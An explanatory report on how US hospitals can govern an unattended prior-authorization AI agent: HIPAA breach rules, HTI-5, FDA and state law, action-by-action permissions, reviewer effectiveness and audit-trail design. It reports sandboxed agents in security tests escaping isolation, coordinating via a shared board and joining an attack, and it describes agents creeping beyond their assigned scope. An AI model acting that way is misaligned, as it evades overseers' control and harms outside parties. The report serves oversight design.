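Under HIPAA, an impermissible use or disclosure of unsecured PHI counts as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital has to consider how sensitive the data were, who received them, whether anyone viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk. If a file goes to the wrong insurer, the hospital may be able to show a low probability of compromise if the insurer confirms that it deleted the file, since insurers must also protect PHI, but it probably could not if the file went to a stranger.

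After a breach, the hospital must notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also tell the news media there. The hospital reports breaches that affect fewer than 500 people to HHS once a year.

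An agent can reach these thresholds quickly. Suppose a software update makes the hypothetical agent attach the previous patient's letter to each request. It would expose 400 patients on the first day and pass 500 on the second. If nobody noticed until an insurer denied a request on the seventh day, it would have exposed about 2,800 patients. An employee who attached the wrong letter would usually expose one.

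The 60 days start when somebody at the hospital knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a hospital logs every step its agent takes but never reads the logs, HHS might count the 60 days from an earlier date than the hospital expected. If the vendor is legally the hospital's agent, in the sense of someone who acts for another, the vendor's knowledge also counts as the hospital's. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report problems within days, although HIPAA gives business associates up to 60.

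HIPAA also excuses some mistakes, such as when an employee opens the wrong chart in good faith while doing their job and doesn't use or share what they saw. The exception covers workforce members and people acting under the hospital's authority. Software has no good faith to assess, and it is unclear whether a hospital could use the exception when its agent opens the wrong chart.

### What certified software no longer has to disclose

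The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), part of HHS, runs the certification program for electronic health records (EHRs). Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's funding, intended use, training data, validation and known risks. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a new rule called HTI-5 ends both this requirement and the developers' duty to manage the tool's risks on December 28, 2026.

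The rule removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC had proposed removing 34, including all 13 on privacy and security, but kept those 13 after healthcare providers objected that they would have to verify the security functions themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have little bargaining power with vendors, according to an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*).

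ONC argued for dropping the source attributes on the grounds that clinicians rarely looked at them during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety should be left to the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. Most public comments opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic notes that some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams. That objection is convincing for agents, since an unattended agent has no clinician at the screen to read a label. A small hospital's weak bargaining position is as much of a problem when it asks for validation data as when it asks for security features, but ONC addressed this only for security.

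The old requirement would have covered agents unevenly. It applied to tools that came with certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so an agent bought separately could fall outside it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines a predictive tool as technology "intended to support decision-making". An agent that gathers evidence for a nurse clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether one that submits the form itself does, because nobody at the hospital makes a decision for it to support.

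Hospitals can still ask for the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. For an agent, the hospital would need to add items the list was never designed for, such as which tools the agent can call and how often it completes the whole task correctly.

Certification still covers the connections an agent uses. Three of ONC's criteria cover prior-authorization interfaces that the hypothetical agent could use. Meeting them shows that the software can exchange the right messages, but not that the answers in those messages are true. In its new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants future interfaces to "move beyond read-only interactions". If it succeeds, vendors' technical limits on writing to records will protect hospitals less than they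 do now, and the hospital's own permissions will matter more.

### Why the FDA's guidance fits poorly

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2022, explains how the FDA interprets the exemption.

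The software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyze medical images or certain signals, such as those from a diagnostic test. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations that such software presents", as the statute puts it (quoted in Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026), so that they do not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

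An unattended agent that orders a drug meets neither of the last two criteria. It gives nobody a recommendation, and no professional reviews the basis before the order takes effect. Logging its reasoning afterwards would not help, because the review has to come before the decision. The 2026 revision made the FDA's approach more flexible, for example by tolerating software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but somebody still has to receive that recommendation. The guidance never specifically mentions AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

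Software that fails the four criteria is a device only if it is also intended for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Congress separately exempted software for a hospital's administrative support, including billing and claims. There is a good argument that this exemption covers the invented agent, because it completes an insurer's form and does not choose the treatment. The argument would weaken if the hospital expanded the agent's work. If the agent suggested a cheaper scan because the insurer was more likely to approve it, a clinician would have to review the suggestion. If it changed the order itself, the hospital might be running an unapproved medical device.

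A vendor's statement that its product "is not a device" is useful only if it lists the actions it covers, and the hospital should ask for that list in writing.

### Voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones. It recommends a formal governance structure, privacy protections and openness with patients, data security, continuous quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, checks for risk and bias, and staff training.

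The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose its accreditation by ignoring it. But a patient's lawyer might use it in court as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done. Its most relevant advice for agents is to keep checking a tool after the hospital starts using it, and to check more often when the tool has a greater effect on care. It doesn't say when a hospital may let an agent act without a person's approval.

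### State laws and the EU

State laws on AI in prior authorization mostly restrict insurers. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial personally since July 2026.

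There is some evidence that this kind of review matters. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI from outside companies to assess prior-authorization requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, which raised the total to 84%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained and Nonalgorithmic describes. WISeR's vendors earn part of their income from savings on denials, so the figures may not apply to AI from vendors with other incentives.

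These laws protect patients from wrong denials, but they generally let insurers approve requests automatically. If the hypothetical agent overstates a patient's therapy, the insurer's software could approve the scan within seconds, without anyone at either organization having read the claim. The laws would not then protect the hospital from its own agent's false statements.

Some state laws bind hospitals and clinicians. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record, to review the records the AI creates and tell patients they are using it. In California, a message to a patient that contains clinical information from generative AI must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The disclaimer is unnecessary if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, so a hospital that stops reviewing messages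 must start adding disclaimers. A health system operating in several states will need either separate settings for each state or one configuration that meets the strictest law.

The EU AI Act matters to an American hospital mainly if the hospital also operates in Europe or its vendor builds one product for both markets. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and organizations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. HIPAA's period is six years, so an American hospital can't rely on a vendor's compliance with the EU rule to decide how long to keep its logs.

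### The duties side by side

| Duty | What satisfies it for a human user | What is unsettled for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Access rights that match the person's job | How narrow the rights must be when the task changes from one chart to the next |
| Unique identification | A personal login that nobody shares | Whether the agent may ever act under an employee's ID |
| Audit controls | An EHR access log that staff review | How much of the trajectory to record, and how large a sample to examine |
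| Integrity | Permissions, and checks for tampering | Whether a false entry by an authorized agent is an "improper alteration" |
| Authentication | A password and a second factor | Whether a valid key is enough if the vendor has changed the model |
| Transmission security | Encrypted connections | How to prevent a secure transmission to the wrong recipient |
| Minimum necessary | Limits by role, and training | How much of a chart software may search to find one fact |
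| Business associate agreement | None for employees; required for outside companies that handle PHI | Whether the vendor may use PHI to improve its models |
| Retention | Six years for policies and required records | Whether the six years apply to raw logs and trajectories |
| Breach notification | Notice within 60 days of discovery; prompt notice to HHS from 500 people | When unread logs start the clock, and whether the good-faith exception applies |
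| FDA device rules | None for a clinician's own judgment | Where administrative work ends and a medical function begins |
| State law | Review by a licensed professional where the law requires it | Whether a later check of a sample counts as review |

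## Deciding what the agent may do alone

The rules leave each hospital to decide which actions its agent may take without approval. Prior authorization involves actions as different as opening a note and telling an insurer that a treatment has failed, so the hospital needs to list each action separately and decide whether the agent may take it alone.

### From a job description to a list of actions

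The software company Oracle is developing agents that help with incoming referrals. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) points out that a phrase like "automating intake" covers several decisions. The agent may read a document, suggest where it should go, place information in a queue or update a record. A hospital that approves "intake" has approved all four, though a wrong suggestion does much less damage than a wrong entry in the record.

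A hospital can make its own list by noting every point at which the agent reads from or writes to another system. It should then split any action whose consequences vary into separate entries. For example, two MRI requests may reach the insurer through the same interface and in the same format, but one relies on a letter that lists six weeks of physical therapy, and the other on the agent's judgment that home exercises count as therapy. The hospital might let the agent send the first alone and hold the second for a nurse.

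Each action then needs an entry that a reviewer can check. For the invented agent, the entry for submitting a request might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for "submit a request to the insurer" |
|---|---|
| Data read | The order, the insurance details, the insurer's questionnaire and the documents that support the answers |
| System written to | The insurer's prior-authorization interface or web portal |
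| Preconditions | The order is still active; the patient's identifiers match on every document; each answer points to a passage in the chart |
| Undoing it | Staff can amend or cancel the request within a day, but cannot take back the patient's data |
| Worst plausible harm | A wrong answer leads to a denial that delays cancer treatment, or the insurer pays because of a false statement |
| Accountable person | The manager of the prior-authorization team, with a named physician for clinical answers |
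| What forces escalation | Missing or conflicting evidence, a failed identity match, or a question that is new to the hospital |

The preconditions guard against outdated data, among other things. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* notes that an agent's information about a patient is only as recent as its last synchronization with the EHR. If the agent loads an order for a scan at nine and the physician cancels it at ten, the agent may still ask the insurer at eleven to approve the scan. Ordinary software can prevent this by rereading the order just before the request goes out.

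Hospitals should also choose escalation conditions that software can test. The rule "escalate when unsure" depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, so it can miss the errors the model makes confidently, which are the most dangerous. The rule "escalate when two documents give different numbers of therapy sessions" covers fewer cases but is easier to enforce.

Anything missing from the list should be off limits. The same chapter describes "scope creep", in which an agent takes on a neighboring task because its instructions are ambiguous. An agent with permission to route messages might infer that a test result needs follow-up and draft a patient message that no clinician requested. A list of prohibited actions probably wouldn't have included this helpful step, because the hospital had never considered it.

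### Sensitive data and irreversible actions

Hospitals are used to ranking risk by how sensitive the data is. In *Healthcare AI Governance*, Chase W. Hughes (2026) writes that their access controls answer the question "Who may see what?" He thinks that was enough when the user was a person, whose working hours, judgment and clicking speed limited the damage. For an agent, he would ask whether staff can reverse the action, whether it involves a live system of record, and how far the effects spread before someone notices.

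One example is a company whose software reads a chart, assigns the billing codes and creates the claim without anyone retyping it. A ranking by data sensitivity would treat the software and a human coder alike because both read the same chart, but the software's mistakes go straight into a bill.

The two rankings disagree about many ordinary actions:

| Action | Sensitivity of the data | How easily staff can undo it |
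|---|---|---|
| Read an HIV test result in the chart | High | The record has not changed |
| Save a draft that contains a full medical history | High | Easily, by deleting the draft |
| Cancel an MRI appointment | Low | With difficulty, once another patient has the slot |
| Withdraw a prior-authorization request | Low | By resubmitting it, but the insurer's seven days start again |
| Change the fax number stored for an insurer | None, since it is not patient data | Easily for the number, but not for pages already sent |

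If 50 of the day's 400 requests went to one insurer by fax, one wrong digit in its fax number could send 50 patients' records to a stranger. A hospital that judged actions only by sensitivity would guard the first two actions closely but might let the agent edit fax numbers freely.

Reversibility is therefore the better starting point, but hospitals also need to consider sensitivity. Hughes argues from examples, without data on actual incidents, and the argument is weakest for disclosures. A hospital cannot take back a disclosed list of appointment dates or a disclosed set of psychiatric notes, but the notes could do the patient far more harm. An agent can also disclose data when it reads a record, if it sends the text to an outside model. When an action sends data outside the hospital, the hospital should set stricter permissions for more sensitive data.

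Whether staff can undo an action also depends on when they learn of it. The invented hospital can cancel a false request within a day, but if it first learns of the error from a denial on the seventh day, the patient has lost a week. If the insurer approves the request, the patient may have had the scan before anyone notices. An action is reversible in practice only if the hospital usually discovers errors while it can still correct them. The entry for each action should therefore state when the hospital usually discovers an error and how late it can still correct one.

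### The AMA framework and authority maps

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, writes that such agents must be backed by evidence and maintain high-quality performance. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in what situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the questions also guide the association's approach to liability and licensure.

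This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to act, and it requires evidence for each task and situation. If the agent in the example has handled MRI requests for back pain accurately, the hospital has learned little about how well it would handle chemotherapy requests, where the insurer's criteria may depend on the stage of a tumor. And if an agent must maintain its performance, the hospital cannot rely on old results indefinitely to let it act alone, especially after the vendor changes the model.

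The framework is not law, and the AMA has an interest in preserving physicians' authority. In June its delegates had adopted policies calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI is involved in care or coverage decisions (Physicians Practice, 2026). Prior authorization is a coverage decision, so a hospital that follows the AMA's position would want a physician to oversee the agent even though its work looks administrative. The physician could do this by setting the rules for clinical answers and examining the results, without approving all 400 requests.

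Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that at the end of October the AMA added a framework on how different parties should share responsibility for the decisions, actions and failures of clinical AI. To apply such principles, a hospital still has to name the people responsible for each of its agents and set that agent's permissions.

Tsipursky (2026), in *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, proposes an authority map that covers every agent, including those in pilots. For each agent, the map names the person responsible for it and lists which systems and data the agent can use, what it may do alone, and what it needs a person to authorize. The map supplements the hospital's access-control list, which can show that an agent may open a patient's record, but not whether it may message the patient, change an appointment or delegate a task to another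 agent.

Tsipursky, a consultant, makes this proposal in an opinion piece and offers no evidence that hospitals with such maps have fewer incidents. But a hospital would have trouble governing its agents without something similar. He cites a September 2026 survey of 250 US healthcare leaders in which 72% reported AI tools or agents running without formal IT approval. To make the map, a hospital would at least have to find these tools and agents.

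The people who use an agent should help decide what it may do alone. Josephson reports that Judy Molenaar, security chief at the health-data network Surescripts, described a process there that includes legal, privacy, product, IT, software and medical informatics staff. A clinician may recognize a problem that a software test would miss, and an application that works well technically may create more work than staff can handle.

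Mapping each agent separately can miss what several agents do together. Tsipursky reports that during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that the agents had reached milestones they probably could not have reached individually. These agents were in security tests, so the incident does not show how likely hospital agents are to do anything similar.

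A more ordinary problem is that one agent may treat another's mistake as fact. Suppose the invented agent records an insurer's decision as "approved" when it was "pended". As long as only staff read that entry, they can correct it. But if the hospital then adds a scheduling agent that books a scan whenever an approval appears, the patient could have a scan the insurer won't pay for. The first agent hasn't changed, but one of its actions has become harder to undo. The hospital should therefore review an agent's map whenever another system starts acting on that agent's output.

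### What a click to accept is worth

Most hospitals have a person click to accept actions they don't trust an agent to take alone. James Blum, chief health information officer at University of Iowa Health Care, told HealthLeaders that everyone agrees on the need for "humans in the loop", but "we clearly haven't been able to figure that out yet."

The main weakness of requiring a person to click to approve the agent's work is automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system more than they should. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, drawing on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, says this bias gets worse when people are busy and when the output looks confident and tidy. It also gets worse as the system improves, because reviewers who rarely find an error stop expecting one. The chapter gives the example of a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations without incident and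 reads the next one less carefully. The number is only illustrative, so hospitals cannot use it to estimate how many errors their own reviewers would miss.

The volume of requests affects how carefully employees can check them. If one employee had to approve all 400 daily requests in an eight-hour shift, each request would get 72 seconds, which is hardly enough to open a scanned letter and count therapy sessions. Four employees would each check 100 requests a day, with just under five minutes for each. If the agent makes a false statement in one request in a hundred, each reviewer would see about one false statement a day. If a better model cut the rate to one in a thousand, each reviewer would see one about every ten working days and would have even less reason to look closely.

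Reviewers sometimes disagree with software. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, Texas clinicians approved many requests that the AI had not. But the AI had left those cases for them to decide, and deciding an open case takes more thought than accepting a completed form. The pilot's results also don't show how many of the AI's approvals a clinician would have overturned.

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the review queue, with the software set so that it can never submit them. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 false statements planted over a month, their catch rate is 75%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Repeating the test on busy and quiet days would show how much the rate falls as volume rises.

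Other measures take less work but are harder to interpret. OpenCoreEMR's *Beyond Automation Bias with a Human Signature*, a vendor's proposal, recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each output, how often they override the agent, how many approvals come faster than a minimum time for the task, and whether a second reviewer who cannot see the first decision agrees with it. A very low override rate could mean that the agent is excellent or that reviewers aren't reading its outputs, and a hospital can plant errors to find out which.

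The review screen matters as well. Josephson asks whether the reviewer can see the source information and any uncertainty, and can correct a suggestion before it enters the workflow. For the back-pain patient, a useful screen would show the answer "six weeks of therapy" beside the letter that lists five, and mark the home exercises as the agent's interpretation. If the screen showed only the finished form and an approval button, the nurse would have no way to check the answer before approving it.

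### Checking fewer requests more carefully

If reviewers approve everything quickly, the hospital may do better to have them check fewer requests, but more carefully. They could review the requests that software flags as unusual or uncertain, along with a random sample of the rest.

The hypothetical hospital can spare one employee for eight hours a day to check the agent's 400 daily requests, four of which are false. The employee could spend 72 seconds on every request, or six minutes on each of 80 requests, made up of 60 exceptions and a random sample of 20. Suppose the 72-second check catches 40% of false requests and the six-minute check catches 90%. A real hospital would have to replace these invented rates with its own.

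| Arrangement | False requests caught per day, out of four |
|---|---|
| Hurried check of all 400 | 1.6 |
| Careful check of 80, when the exceptions include three of the four | 2.8 |
| Careful check of 80, when the exceptions include only one of the four | 1.1 |

With these numbers, checking fewer requests is safer if the exceptions include at least two of the four false ones. Whether exception review is safer therefore depends on how well the software identifies doubtful cases. If the agent misreads one clinic's letters and reports no uncertainty, the software will not flag those requests.

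The random sample is meant to reveal such blind spots. It catches few errors directly, but it lets the hospital estimate how many remain among the unflagged requests. After 20 working days, the employee would have checked only 400 of these. If all 400 were correct, the hospital could be reasonably confident that the error rate among unflagged requests was below about 0.75%, which would still allow two or three false requests a day.

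Reviewing only a sample of the agent's actions does not protect a patient whose request falls outside the sample, so it suits only some actions. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, reviewing actions after the fact is acceptable only when staff can readily reverse them, the volume is too high to approve each one, and the hospital can detect unusual actions before they cause harm. The chapter recommends that a person approve every clinical order and every change to a medication list. For prior authorization, it treats individual review as optional when the risk is low.

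That last judgment is hard to reconcile with the chapter's own conditions, because the hospital cannot take back the data once a request is in the insurer's system. The hospital can resolve much of this conflict by letting the agent submit only those requests in which software has matched the patient's identifiers and found explicit support for every answer. It can hold the rest for reviewers, who would see them before submission, while they can still prevent the harm.

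### Permissions for the prior-authorization agent

The invented hospital might make the following decisions. It would have to enforce them with technical limits and could revise them as it gathered evidence.

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the chart for evidence | Alone, starting with the relevant clinic and dates | The search changes nothing in the record, and the limits reduce how much data the model vendor receives |
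| Save a draft questionnaire in the EHR | Alone | Staff can correct or delete it, and the insurer has not seen it |
| Submit a request in which the chart explicitly supports every answer | Alone | Software can check the identifiers and sources first, and staff can amend the request |
| Submit a request in which an answer needs clinical judgment | Held for a nurse or physician | The insurer would read the agent's interpretation as a fact |
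| Send extra documents at the insurer's request | Held | The hospital cannot take the data back, and a vague request could cover years of notes |
| Record the insurer's decision on the order | Alone, if the reference number and decision code match | Staff can correct it, provided no other system acts on it first |
| Withdraw a request | Held | A new request would restart the insurer's clock |
| Attest to medical need without a clinician's statement | Forbidden | The insurer would rely on a statement that no clinician had made |
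| Change the order, for example to a cheaper scan | Forbidden | This is a treatment decision, and the software might count as an unapproved medical device |

The third entry is the most debatable because it lets the agent send patient data outside the hospital with nobody watching. The case for it is that the insurer has asked for this information and an employee would send the same documents. The main remaining risks are a wrong patient, a wrong recipient or a misread passage. Software can reliably check the patient and recipient. It can also confirm that a cited passage exists, but not always that the agent has interpreted it correctly, so these requests belong in the random sample.

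The hospital forbids these two actions, rather than allowing them with approval, so that the physician has to write the statement or change the order personally. If approval were enough, the agent would keep proposing cheaper scans and completed attestations, and a busy physician might click to accept them.

An agent with these permissions should always be free to stop and pass a case to staff, since a needless escalation takes them only a few minutes. But too many escalations would recreate the original problem. If the agent escalated 60 requests a day, one employee could check them carefully in six hours and spend the other two on the sample. If it escalated 200, the same employee would have less than two and a half minutes for each, even without the sample. The manager would then have to add staff, or find out why so many requests were unclear and ask the outside clinics for better letters.

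Holding a request also delays care. The back-pain patient's request might wait over a weekend for a nurse, which is probably acceptable for a routine MRI. For an urgent scan, the hospital would need someone on call with access to the chart and the authority to decide.

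## Building an audit trail that an investigator can rely on

Suppose the invented agent told the insurer that the back-pain patient had completed six weeks of physical therapy, and three months later the insurer asks where that answer came from. The letter lists only five weeks, so under the hospital's own permissions the agent should have held the request for a nurse. The compliance officer has to find out why it went out anyway, and nobody was watching when it did. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that agents will normally work unwatched. An agent works faster than anyone can follow, so staff have to supervise it through its record.

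### What an access log leaves out

Hospitals already log who opened a patient's record, what they did and when, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026). For this request, the log might show that the user PRIORAUTH-AGENT opened a scanned letter in patient 347's chart at 9:14 and saved a questionnaire at 9:16. This level of detail is enough to investigate an employee who looked at a neighbor's chart without a reason.

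The EHR audit log doesn't help the compliance officer much. Its entries show that the agent opened the scanned letter, but not what text the model received from it. They don't show what started the agent's work on this patient, which version of the model was running, or what instructions it had. They also don't show which rule let the request go without a nurse, or who had given the agent that authority. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that EHR audit logs do not capture the use of AI models.

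The agent's own software usually keeps a log too, but developers design these logs mainly to find faults. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes replaying existing agent logs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could do little more than flag risky types of action. A hospital with logs like these could not check even a simple rule such as "a nurse approves the form before the agent sends it".

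### The fuller record, field by field

Noori and colleagues propose a standard called MedLog, which creates a record each time a medical AI model runs. Its nine fields cover technical details such as timestamps, the model, the user, the patient or claim concerned, the inputs, the intermediate steps, the outputs, the outcome and any feedback. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical AI, includes the event that triggered a decision, the policies that applied, the level of risk and the required sign-offs. Drawing on both, the invented hospital could record the following for each step:

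| Field | Entry for the back-pain request |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | A number for this step, the number of the step before it, and one number shared by every step on the request |
| Times | When the action took effect, and when the log received the entry |
| Trigger | A physician's new MRI order at 9:12 |
| Actor | The agent's own ID, taken from its credential |
| On behalf of | The prior-authorization team |
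| Model | The exact version and settings |
| Instructions | The version of the prompt and of the list of tools |
| What the model received | The version of each document, and the text as it reached the model |
| Action and details | "Submit", with the patient, the insurer, each answer and the attachments |
| Rule | Submission rule, version 3; result: passed |
| Approval | None required, or the nurse's ID, the time and the exact form approved |
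| Result | The insurer's receipt number and reply, or the reason the action failed |

A clinic may correct its letter after the agent reads it, so a link to the current letter could show the officer a document that the agent never saw. The trail needs the extracted text as well as the scan, because text-recognition software can misread a handwritten 5 as a 6. If the stored text contains "6 weeks", the text recognition was at fault, but if it contains "5 weeks", the officer should look at the model.

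The details of the action are also easy to omit. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard lists seven minimum audit fields for agents but does not require details such as the recipient. An investigator could not tell from the entry "submitted a request" whether the file went to the right insurer.

The hospital also has to choose how much detail to record about the agent's work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents, says that a record of each run supports only a coarse audit, while a record of each tool call and its details lets software enforce safety rules. To find out why a statement was false, an investigator needs each statement linked to its evidence. For prior authorization, that means linking every answer on the form to a passage in the chart. Tracing individual words gives more detail, but the survey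 describes it as the most resource-intensive option, and the hospital would rarely need it.

Keeping this record need not noticeably slow the agent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found in tests that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. At that rate, the agent's 1,200 daily writes would take about ten seconds longer in total. Storing and protecting the records would require more resources.

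There is already some evidence that hospitals learn from such records. Noori and colleagues used MedLog for about three months with a model that warns of deterioration in an intensive care unit in Bern. The records showed that 16.5% of alarms came within an hour of admission, when a physician was usually already paying close attention, so the unit stopped sending physicians those alarms. MedLog's four pilots covered prediction, monitoring and quality reporting, so they show little about how well the system would help an investigator reconstruct what an unattended agent did.

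### What FHIR can and cannot hold

FHIR has two standard resources for this information. An AuditEvent records an event, such as a program opening a letter, and the system that answered the request often creates this record. The software that creates a piece of data also prepares a Provenance resource, which records how the data came to exist. The EHR would therefore write an AuditEvent when the agent opened the letter, and the agent's software would write a Provenance resource when it saved the questionnaire.

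The table compares the current AuditEvent, from HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, with the proposed next version of Provenance, from HL7's *Resource Provenance*. Both use "agent" for anyone or anything that takes part, including a nurse, so an "agent" field may not refer to an AI agent.

| What the investigator needs | AuditEvent | Provenance | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | `agent.who` | `agent.who` | Nothing, if the AI agent has its own ID |
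| For whom | No standard field | `agent.onBehalfOf` | A way to name software as the party that delegated |
| Trigger | `basedOn` | `basedOn` | Triggers that are not orders or tasks, such as a timer |
| What the agent read | `entity.what` and `entity.query` | `entity.what` | The text that reached the model after scanning |
| Rule | `agent.policy` | `policy` | The result of the check |
| Model and instructions | No dedicated field | Links to separate records | A requirement to include them |
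| Approval | A second actor | A second actor, and a digital signature | In AuditEvent, a link to the exact content approved |

The missing "for whom" field in AuditEvent is a known problem. An HL7 change request explains that when an entry names several actors, it may be unclear who worked for whom. HL7 has since drafted an extension that adds the field, but labels it experimental. The hospital can use the extension if its EHR and log software both support it, or record the information in Provenance.

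HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in development, requires software to label any resource that AI has influenced. The software may also attach a Provenance resource that links to a description of the AI system, the prompt, the input data and any human reviewer. The label shows only that AI was involved, so a hospital with an unattended agent should make the Provenance resource compulsory in its own contract.

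The guide has had little use with agents that act alone. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a meeting where a developer reported that the guide worked in two German practices with about ten doctors. In those practices, a doctor approves the AI's suggestions before the software saves them. The participants agreed that the guide does not cover chains of AI models. If the invented hospital used one model to read the scan and another to complete the form, it would need a separate Provenance resource for each step.

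FHIR records also don't cover what the agent does in systems that don't use FHIR. When the agent fills in a form on an insurer's web portal, for example, the portal may not produce an AuditEvent that the hospital can read. The agent's software would then have to create the entry itself and store the confirmation that the portal displays.

### Whose name goes on the action

Many AI agents log in to other systems through a shared service account, according to *Securing A Multi-Agent AI Solution Focused on User Context* (Chukwudozie, 2026). This is convenient because IT staff set up only one set of permissions. But if the prior-authorization agent, a scheduling agent and a nightly billing program all use the account SVC-INTEGRATION, every entry they create in the EHR's log carries that name. The officer could guess from the time and type of action which program was responsible, but could not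 prove it. A better search tool would not help, because the EHR never received information about which program was acting.

Giving each agent its own credential solves this problem:

1. The hospital registers the agent and gives it an ID and a private key that no other program has.
2. The agent's software uses the key to sign a request for access.
3. An authorization server checks the signature and issues a token, a short-lived electronic pass that contains the agent's ID.
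4. The agent's software presents the token with each request to the EHR.
5. The EHR takes the ID from the token and writes it into the log.

If the log takes the user's identity from the token, the name it records doesn't depend on anything the model writes. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, a guide to using AuditEvent, uses this method.

An "on behalf of" field records who gave the agent its authority. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft that no standards body has endorsed, gives a sample record that names the agent, the user it acts for, and the full chain of delegation. The chain matters because existing authorization software typically keeps only the most recent caller, as Tallam (2026) observes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. If the prior-authorization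 agent asked a second agent to fetch a document, the log might name only the second one.

For an unattended agent, the hospital still has to decide whose name belongs in that field. The physician who ordered the MRI is a poor choice because they may not know the agent exists. Naming the prior-authorization team would be accurate, since its manager is accountable for the agent's submissions. If a nurse approves a held request, the entry for that submission should also name the nurse.

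An approval needs to be tied to the exact content that the person approved. In Zhao's made-up teaching example, a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, but the authorization server has no permission on file for it, so the click does not show that the email met the company's policy. The invented hospital could have the same problem if a nurse approved a form at 10:00 and the agent changed an answer at 10:05. To prevent this, a separate server should store the approval with a fingerprint of the exact form, and refuse to send any form that doesn't match.

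*Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alzahrani and Alaskar, 2026) reports an experiment in which a log misidentified agents because it took identity from the wrong source. Alzahrani and Alaskar had built the system, Connexin, for clinical research. It isolated the agents from each other and passed all messages through a central relay. The relay kept the agents to their permitted routes, but its log recorded some actions under the wrong agent. An incident review that trusted the log would have investigated the wrong model. Connexin had passed its own tests, which checked only that it worked as designed.

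Alzahrani and Alaskar fixed the log by taking each agent's identity from its credential instead of from the message. With this and several other protections in place, the relay added a median of 0.53 milliseconds to sending a message, up from 0.29. The experiment used two scripted agents on one computer, with no language model, so it cannot show how often a hospital's agents would cause such errors. It does show that a hospital should not accept isolation as evidence that the log is right, and should ask the vendor where the identity in each entry comes from and whether the log also identifies the agent behind every refused action.

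### What the model's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. For the back-pain request, the log might include the sentence "The clinic's letter documents six weeks of therapy." MedLog treats this text as an optional part of the record, and some vendors provide only a summary of it or nothing.

The officer should use this text as a lead. It points to the letter, which the officer can compare with the answer on the form, but it does not prove that the letter produced the answer. A model generates its reasoning the same way it generates other text, and it can leave out something that affected the result. Here, the later note about home exercises may have turned five weeks into six, even though the note does not appear in the reasoning.

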